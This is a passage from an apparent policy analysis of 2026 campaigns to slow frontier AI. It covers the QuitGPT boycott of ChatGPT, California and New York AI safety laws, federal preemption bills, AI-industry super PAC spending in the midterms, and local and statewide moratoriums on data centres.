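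Claude's gains were clearer. It reached first place in Apple's American app store on the Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier. By Monday it was the most downloaded app in the country across all phone systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday, so some of the new users were paying.

But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT's app had about 250 million daily users worldwide, which suggests that Claude's had about 4 million. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users rose by 10%, or roughly 400,000, while ChatGPT's rose by 3%, or about 7 million, as people went back to work.

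The surge in uninstalls lasted at least four days. Lee's figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they do not show when the rate returned to normal. Any effect on ChatGPT's total audience was too small or too brief to stop its growth. According to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), OpenAI's Adam Fry said on 2 November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier.

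That implies ChatGPT had about a billion users in early September. It gained roughly 100 million in the six months after the Pentagon deal, much slower growth than in the previous autumn. The boycott may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may competition from better products.

The number of paying customers also rose. OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February, and more than 100 million paying users by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the December figure includes both groups, the total grew by about 70%.

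### Why changing chatbots may not slow the race

The historian Rutger Bregman thinks boycotts work best when they are narrow and easy. In *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), he argued that OpenAI was vulnerable because it was on course to lose $14 billion that year and its market share was collapsing. A company that loses so much depends on its investors, so a fairly small loss of subscribers could matter if it made investors doubt the company's future growth.

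Leaving ChatGPT is easy because there are other good chatbots, but this also limits how much a boycott can slow AI development. QuitGPT recommended open-source models first, then told supporters that "even Claude or Gemini are better than ChatGPT". Anthropic and Google can spend the money from new subscribers on training their next models.

If all 200,000 people who cancelled had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year. That is about a tenth of 1% of its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which was almost $50 billion in September, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. If three quarters of those people bought a similar subscription from Anthropic or Google, the frontier firms together would lose only $12 million a year.

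A much bigger boycott might speed up the race. If OpenAI lost enough customers to fall behind, it might try to catch up by releasing models sooner or testing them less, much as trailing players took somewhat more risks in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

Supporters of consumer pressure could reply that Anthropic gave up a government contract and gained customers, which might encourage other firms to set their own limits. That is a good reason to use boycotts against particular uses of AI. But customers were rewarding Anthropic for refusing surveillance and weapons work, not for training its models more slowly, and no frontier firm was offering to slow down.

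Large customers could have more effect than individual subscribers. At the University of Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year. About 4,200 people with $20 monthly subscriptions pay that much in a year. But the university could move its contract to another frontier firm.

In September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marcus's *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) called on the public to boycott every company's generative AI. This would stop money from moving between rivals, but it would be much harder for people who rely on chatbots at work or school. At an event in October, the technology executive Cyrus Beschloss said of people who call themselves anti-AI that "they're using it" (TechSpot, *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?*, 2026). ChatGPT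 gained 200 million users that autumn, most of them after Marcus's appeal, so any wider boycott was too small to show in its user total.

OpenAI's revenue eventually stalled. It passed $10 billion in the third quarter, up about 50% from the second, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026). But annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months, and the company was running nearly 20% below its forecast for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

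The timing of the missed revenue targets does not fit the boycott, since sales had grown quickly for months after the Pentagon deal. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the miss mainly to the weak debut of GPT-6.2. If that is right, OpenAI lost far more revenue by disappointing customers with a new model than by angering them over surveillance, which gives it a strong reason to build a better model quickly.

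QuitGPT's organisers have since turned to elections. Through QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, they and more than 50 other groups are asking politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC that Brockman helped create.

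## State AI laws, federal preemption and election spending

A law can bind all AI companies at once, whereas a boycott mostly moves money between rivals. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, so the fight over regulation began in the states. It has since included three state bills, repeated attempts in Washington to override state laws, and the 2026 elections. Many of the same companies and investors have been involved each time.

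### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. In its final form it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

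The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such large risks and that a state law could drive companies out of California. Other opponents feared that developers might stop publishing open models, which anyone can download and alter, if they could be liable for what others did with them. Wiener replied that the bill covered only the most expensive models and applied to any company doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving their headquarters.

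Anthropic took a position in between. In July 2024 it asked for changes to the bill, and in August Wiener accepted many of them, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and said that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. That is an odd reason for having no law, since he could have asked for a broader bill. He also worried about holding back innovation, as the industry had. The companies can fairly claim credit for the veto, because they publicly asked for it and Newsom gave one of their reasons.

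### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around those ideas. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

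New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite much of it. The table gives the rewritten version.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
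| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Close to SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a means of full shutdown | Published and followed | Published and followed |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
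| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The two signed laws require disclosure and safety plans but don't limit the pace of development. A firm that publishes its plan, follows it and reports its accidents may train a model of any size as quickly as it likes. PauseAI's proposal would make training illegal above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

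SB 1047's ban on risky releases was the provision most likely to delay a model, but Wiener left it out of SB 53. New York's legislature passed a similar ban, with fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Technology companies lobbied Governor Hochul for changes, and she proposed replacing the bill with language close to California's. In the end, she had the ban removed and the fines cut by 90%, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Wiener also added outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but dropped them before the final vote, after industry groups had opposed the bill.

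The penalties also shrank. A firm that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined $100 million for a first violation of SB 1047. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI now takes in every ten minutes.

These laws still help campaigners by letting a state punish a firm for breaking its own safety plan. The largest firms had already published such plans voluntarily, but could have abandoned them at any time. A firm may still rewrite its plan, but California requires it to publish the new version and explain the change. In the two-firm example, the laws don't change the temptation to race, because they add no penalty for racing. They could slightly raise the chance that somebody notices a broken agreement, because firms must report incidents and some employees have legal protection when they report dangers.

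Audits, at least, returned to the agenda in California in 2026, this time with OpenAI's support.

### Attempts to override the states

AI companies that operate nationally dislike following different rules in different states, and some would like very few rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied a version of the moratorium to federal broadband funding, so that states that kept regulating AI could lose money.

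Opposition to the moratorium was much broader than the movement to slow AI. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Child safety groups worried about chatbots, musicians wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices, and populists such as Steve Bannon distrusted the technology companies. Amodei also argued against it. The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state has a law protecting musicians' voices. She had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support, saying it did not protect children, creators and conservatives well enough. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

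The coalition deserves credit, since Blackburn's stated reasons were the ones its members had been giving. But it was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who favoured preemption had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. By November, Republican leaders were trying again, this time looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but they failed.

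On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the threat depended on courts blocking the laws or states backing down out of fear. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and California's SB 53 took effect on schedule in January.

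In 2026 the supporters of preemption began to offer federal safety rules in exchange.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | Offered in return | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Override laws that burden AI development | Some protections, for children among others | Not enacted |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of the leading labs twice a year | Not enacted |
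| Draft Senate bill, September | Override state AI laws | A legal duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the freeze as covering state laws on AI development, which would include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups also opposed it, and an AI safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers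 of advanced systems.

The September draft went further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care to the public on AI firms and let the government stop unsafe models. The draft would still have overridden state laws. Trahan has since produced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. By early December, it was one of three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI. The AI policy publication Transformer found that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

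Supporters of preemption raised their offer in little more than a year. In 2025 they offered no federal safety rules in return, in June 2026 they offered audits, and by September they were offering a power to block models, which SB 53 does not give California. Opponents who kept refusing the deal can take some credit for that. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for slower progress also helped, since the September draft appeared within a week of both.

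Preemption could help people who want to slow AI. A federal power to block a model would apply to every American lab, and a firm could not escape it by moving to another state. But a freeze on state laws in exchange for weak federal rules would stop states from trying anything stronger for years. Campaigners therefore have to judge both what each bill offers and whether the federal government would use the powers it grants.

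### The November permitting bill

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which came before Congress in November 2026, threatened state and local authority in another way. It mainly concerns permits for energy projects and other construction. It matters for AI because data centres need electricity, and supplying it often requires a new gas plant, pipeline or transmission line.

On 13 November, ten days after the midterms, the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that voters had just rejected the AI buildout and that Congress was about to support it anyway. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It objects that the bill would override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies, and would speed up data centre development in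 exchange for "token" protection for electricity customers.

*Oppose the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a Resistbot petition with 850 signatures, claims that the bill would stop courts from cancelling a permit when an agency had broken environmental review law, and would let building continue while the agency corrected its mistake. It also claims that states and tribes would lose authority under the Clean Water Act, which some have used to stop pipelines. A smaller Resistbot petition says the bill would make it more profitable to power data centres from on-site gas plants.

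These summaries come from opponents of the bill. Its sponsors say it would lower costs. If the summaries are right, the bill would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act alone but weaken one of the few ways to limit the supply of compute. A town could still refuse a building permit, but it would have less bargaining power if nobody could delay the power line.

### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that QuitGPT's organisers now campaign against, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledged funding. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, supporting sympathetic candidates in both parties and opposing critics. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a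 committee called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission.

Four people gave almost all of the $75.1 million raised by the network's lead committee, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that the writer Molly White built from official filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may be pledges, or gifts to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

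Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and also has one committee for each party. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead them. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that the network's super PACs raised $12.9 million, including $3.15 million from six Anthropic employees, of which Amodei gave $1 million. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised that amount by the end of June, but outsiders cannot check the figure.

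Anthropic gave that nonprofit $20 million early in 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company has also given it money on condition that none is spent on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because money given for a group's other work frees more of its remaining funds for campaigns. Critics suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would suit its business, though its rivals' donors have just as clear an interest in fewer rules.

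The two networks account for most of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on candidates, and Public First had spent $23.3 million by 22 October. The filings do not always show where the money ended up. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

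### Alex Bores and the 12th District

Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a safely Democratic part of Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target. According to Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, the group wanted to show other legislators what might happen if they regulated AI without the industry's agreement (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Public First wanted to show legislators that they could count on help.

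Much of the money arrived late. On 4 June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed that Think Big had spent $4.2 million against Bores and three groups that favour AI safety had spent $5.5 million for him. By the primary on 23 June, those sums had reached about $8 million and $19 million, according to Rogelberg. AI company employees also gave directly to his campaign, including $186,000 from Anthropic's staff and $57,500 from OpenAI's, although OpenAI's president was funding the effort to defeat him.

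Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, by 39.04% to 35.01% in the unofficial count in *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (PoliticsNY, 2026). City & State (2026) listed OpenAI among the winners. The attacks may have decided the race. If they persuaded about 2% of all voters to switch from Bores to Lasher, Bores would have roughly tied without them.

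There are good reasons to doubt it, though. Forecasters already expected Lasher to win. The governor and the retiring congressman's allies supported him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to back him. Bloomberg and Leading the Future together spent about $18 million, compared with $19 million for Bores. These sums are too close for either side's spending to easily explain the result.

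Leading the Future did keep Bores, a determined regulator, out of Congress. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the two companies. The main difference is probably that Bores would have written AI bills, while Lasher will vote for them. Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had a reason to say so after losing, but $8 million of advertisements about him did make his state law far better known.

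### The November midterms

After New York, the industry's network spent more cautiously. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still held $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

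The table shows how candidates backed by AI super PACs did in four of the most competitive races. The sums and vote shares come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

| Race | Candidate | Backed by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
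| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

About 95% of Leading the Future's spending in these races supported candidates who lost. In South Carolina, the spending may even have hurt Graham, because her opponent, Annie Andrews, used a pro-data-centre committee's support for Graham to call her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

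In its reading of the results, Public First leaves out its own losses. In Florida, it spent $740,000 against another Republican before supporting Singer, who lost to the candidate backed by the industry's network. Both winners in the table were incumbents, and three of the four Republicans lost in a year when Democrats took control of Congress. A candidate's party seems to explain these results better than their position on AI.

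The industry's supporters have a much better record. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed in primaries, 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters when CNBC counted them. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, spoke in July of "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The winners may well be grateful to the group, or at least willing to meet with it.

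A network can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern at Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate of about 92% is therefore weak evidence that its money changed any results.

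### Whether legislators changed course

Super PACs can influence lawmakers without changing election results. White argues that much of their power in Congress comes from fear. If so, the strongest effect of their money would also be the hardest to observe, since a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill because a rival might receive $8 million leaves no public record of the decision.

The visible record is mixed. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act a few months after Leading the Future launched and a month after it announced it would oppose Bores. She was facing re-election, and the group's plans may have influenced her. But the new text followed a law California had already passed, and ordinary lobbying could explain the change just as well. In Congress, two members from different parties were still willing to write a three-year freeze on state laws in June 2026. After that, the bills became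 less favourable to the industry, even though the industry's network still had tens of millions of dollars to spend.

The donors seem to have lost some confidence. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman cancelled his next donation. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, so it can still threaten candidates in 2028. They will fear it less if they believe its support loses them votes.

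The midterm results don't clearly show that voters want to slow AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th, although it had risen faster than any other. Kovacevich concluded in June that it was not a top priority for voters. By November, anger about data centres had helped to decide several important races, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). But people who vote against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills and have no view on how quickly companies should develop frontier AI.

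## Local opposition to data centres

Residents can fight a data centre without changing an AI company's mind, by asking a county board, a city council or a state agency to withhold something the builder needs. By mid-2026, 843 groups across every American state except Hawaii were opposing data centres, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

### Why the sites are vulnerable

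*AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) explained that the chips that train a frontier model generally have to sit together on one site because they constantly exchange data, so training depends on a fairly small number of very large campuses. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of capacity on 40 campuses due to open in 2027, an average of about 600 megawatts each. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry.

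A campus of this size needs land, electricity and usually water for cooling, and often new power lines and substations. Counties and cities control land use, and many cities run the water supply. State agencies issue the air permits a developer needs to run its own gas plant. A developer usually needs all these approvals, so opponents may be able to stop a project by blocking just one. But each body controls only its own part of the project, and a developer can sometimes change the design so that it no longer needs a particular approval.

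### A unanimous vote in Tucson

In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure proposed a data centre complex called Project Blue on 290 acres of county land outside Tucson, Arizona. On 17 June the Pima County supervisors voted 3–2 to sell Beale the land and rezone it. The plan also required Tucson to annex the site, so that the city could supply water for cooling. Residents packed public meetings that summer, and many were angry that a desert city might give its water to a data centre. On 6 August the city council voted 7–0 against the annexation.

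Beale continued the project after the vote. It kept its land deal with the county, switched to a cooling system that would use far less water, and sought power from the local electricity company, which could supply the site without annexation. In December 2025 Arizona's utility regulators approved an agreement to provide 286 megawatts.

The residents won a new design that no longer relied on the city's water, but any opponents who wanted to limit computing power gained only a delay.

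### Counting what opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by its first report | Not given | $64 billion | At least 142 |
| 2025 | Not given | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
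| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The 2025 value comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups grew from 396 to 833. If no project was counted in both quarters of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed 120 projects worth about $198 billion in six months.

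That total combines blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed them separately, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives only a combined figure and offers the project-level data for sale, so outsiders can't easily check the count. If the blocked share was still 28%, as in the first report, opponents blocked about $56 billion of projects in the first half of 2026 and delayed the rest.

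AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to local restrictions by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker ones. If a blocked project moves this way, a count of blocked projects would still include it, even though the developer built the data centre elsewhere.

Local opposition is only one reason projects run late. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the 140 data centres due in 2026 to be delayed. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside local opposition. Sightline's database included only nine cancelled projects in February 2026 (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Even its estimate of delays may be too high. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) disputes a similar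 claim that spread after a news story about imported electrical parts.

### Moratoriums on building

A moratorium on building can stop every new project in an area for a time, whereas a refusal stops only one. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the number of local moratoriums at more than 300 in October 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause building. The table lists the main statewide measures and some of the local ones.

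| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor's order of 14 July pausing new data centres above 50 megawatts | In force |
| New York | Bill passed on 4 June: no state permits above 20 megawatts for one year | Not yet signed |
| Oregon | Pause on air and water-discharge permits, from 9 October | In force until July 2027 |
| Texas | Pause on environmental permits, from 21 September | Ended by 17 November |
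| Maine | Bill to freeze approvals at 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| South Dakota | Two bills for a one-year halt | Did not pass |
| Virginia | Three-year moratorium proposed by a state senator in October | Not enacted |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | Permanent ban, September | In force |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Moratorium through 2031, adopted on 10 August | In force |
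| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months from 30 June | In force |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year from 16 June | In force |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months from 3 August | In force |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | Six months from September 2025 | Original term over |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Choice between a short pause and a one-year moratorium | City chose the short pause |

Most of the local dates come from Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, reported Woodford County's ban and eight new local moratoriums in the same week of September. Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) covers the decision in Memphis.

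New York's order was the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six weeks after the legislature passed a stricter bill, which the North Dakota Legislature describes in a review of such measures. Her order matches much of what opponents wanted, and the legislature's vote probably affected its timing. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported on 2 December that tougher legislation was on its way to Hochul and that many upstate residents were urging her to sign it. The choice between a 20 and a 50 megawatt limit matters to towns facing a medium-sized project, but it makes little difference to frontier training because the average campus in the SemiAnalysis sample is 12 times the higher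 limit.

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, broadly supported the aims of a statewide moratorium bill but vetoed it because it did not exempt a data centre planned for Jay, where a mill had closed in 2023, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. Other statewide bills didn't get that far. Early in 2026 MultiState, which tracks state legislation, was following 14 of them in 11 states, including South Dakota, and none had passed its first chamber.

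Texas is the largest American market for data centres, so its pause worried the industry most. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting for a grid connection. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, which Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, called the latest in a series of escalating efforts before the November election. But Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, reported that two campaign groups had identified 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after the order.

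According to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026), Abbott lost the election, and regulators resumed issuing permits two weeks later. The timing suggests Abbott was responding to voters, but the concession on environmental permits lasted only about eight weeks.

Oregon's pause is due to last longer. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls it a "de facto" moratorium, since the state can delay construction without formally banning it. Projects that already have permits, or won't need any before July 2027, can continue.

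### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

In December 2025 more than 200 groups, led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first member of Congress to support them. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The bill came within four months of the request and matches its main demand, so the groups have a good claim to have influenced it.

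Sanders's draft text would stop work on new AI data centres and upgrades to existing ones, including projects already under construction. It covers any site that firms use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. This second test would apply even if the owner of a site built for AI denied that purpose.

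The moratorium would have no end date. It would end only after Congress had passed laws that did all of the following and expressly lifted it:

- required the federal government to approve AI products as safe before release
- prevented job losses caused by AI and shared the industry's wealth with the public
- stopped new data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment
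- let affected communities reject a data centre
- barred subsidies and required union jobs with strong labour standards.

Firms could keep training models in their existing data centres, since the bill, unlike the later Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets buildings. But the halt on upgrades could stop them from replacing old chips with faster ones, depending on how courts read "upgrading". In that case, firms could not keep adding computing power, which a pause in training alone would allow.

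The export clause is meant to stop the work from moving abroad. The government would have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. No country has laws covering that whole list, so the ban would at first apply to American allies as well as China. It would make it harder for American firms to move the work abroad, but China could still use chips it makes itself.

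Noor thought the bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate, and Congress had not passed it by December 2026.

### Allies with different complaints

Data Center Watch's first report found that opponents of data centres mainly objected to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. In a February 2026 poll cited by Noor, people asked to choose the more worrying of two issues connected with data centres picked utility costs 64% of the time. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports broader opposition than any group worried about extinction is likely to produce by itself.

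Safety campaigners want less computing power to be available for AI training, wherever it is located. A quiet data centre that runs on its own solar plant and uses no water might satisfy its neighbours, but it would worry these campaigners as much as any other.

The AI companies and their developers can therefore try to buy off the residents. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) notes that Amazon and Google have begun to give up the non-disclosure agreements that kept projects secret, and that developers now offer credits towards household bills. Technology executives also pledged at the White House in March to protect Americans from rate rises caused by data centres, although critics told Noor that nobody could enforce the pledge. These concessions to the local campaigns cost the companies money but make it easier to get the next site approved.

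Campaigners disagree about whether to rely on such an alliance. Sanders treats the complaints as one cause. His proposed moratorium could be lifted only after both the federal safety review and the protection of household bills were in place, so Congress could not end it by satisfying the residents alone. The PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes fear that a movement built on general anger at AI would lose sight of catastrophic risk.

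Barkin and colleagues found that, of 20 candidates for governor in November, nine wanted a pause on new building and 11 wanted conditions that a developer could meet. Supporters of the second group may be content once a company has paid for its own power lines, but some environmental groups would be harder to satisfy. Mitch Jones of Food and Water Watch said it remained to be seen "if – not how" the industry could operate without serious harm, which leaves room for a much longer halt.

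The alliance is probably strongest when opposing a particular project and weakest when its members have to agree on what would let building resume. A county board can reject a site without deciding whether AI might wipe out humanity, but it has no power to test a model or limit how one is trained.

### Why unions disagree

Building trades unions, whose members include electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, generally support data centres because building them provides work for their members. Other unions represent people who may lose work to the AI that data centres run. National Nurses United, for example, was a partner in Irreplaceable's October walkout. At the launch of the moratorium bill, Ocasio-Cortez said AI had been responsible for more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025.

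This division is sharper because building a data centre takes many more workers than running one. A hypothetical campus might need 2,000 builders for three years and then employ 150 people permanently. Construction would provide 6,000 person-years of work, which the permanent staff would take 40 years to match. An electricians' union may therefore see a great opportunity where other local people see few lasting jobs. In a place like Jay, which had already lost its mill, even a small permanent workforce may be welcome.

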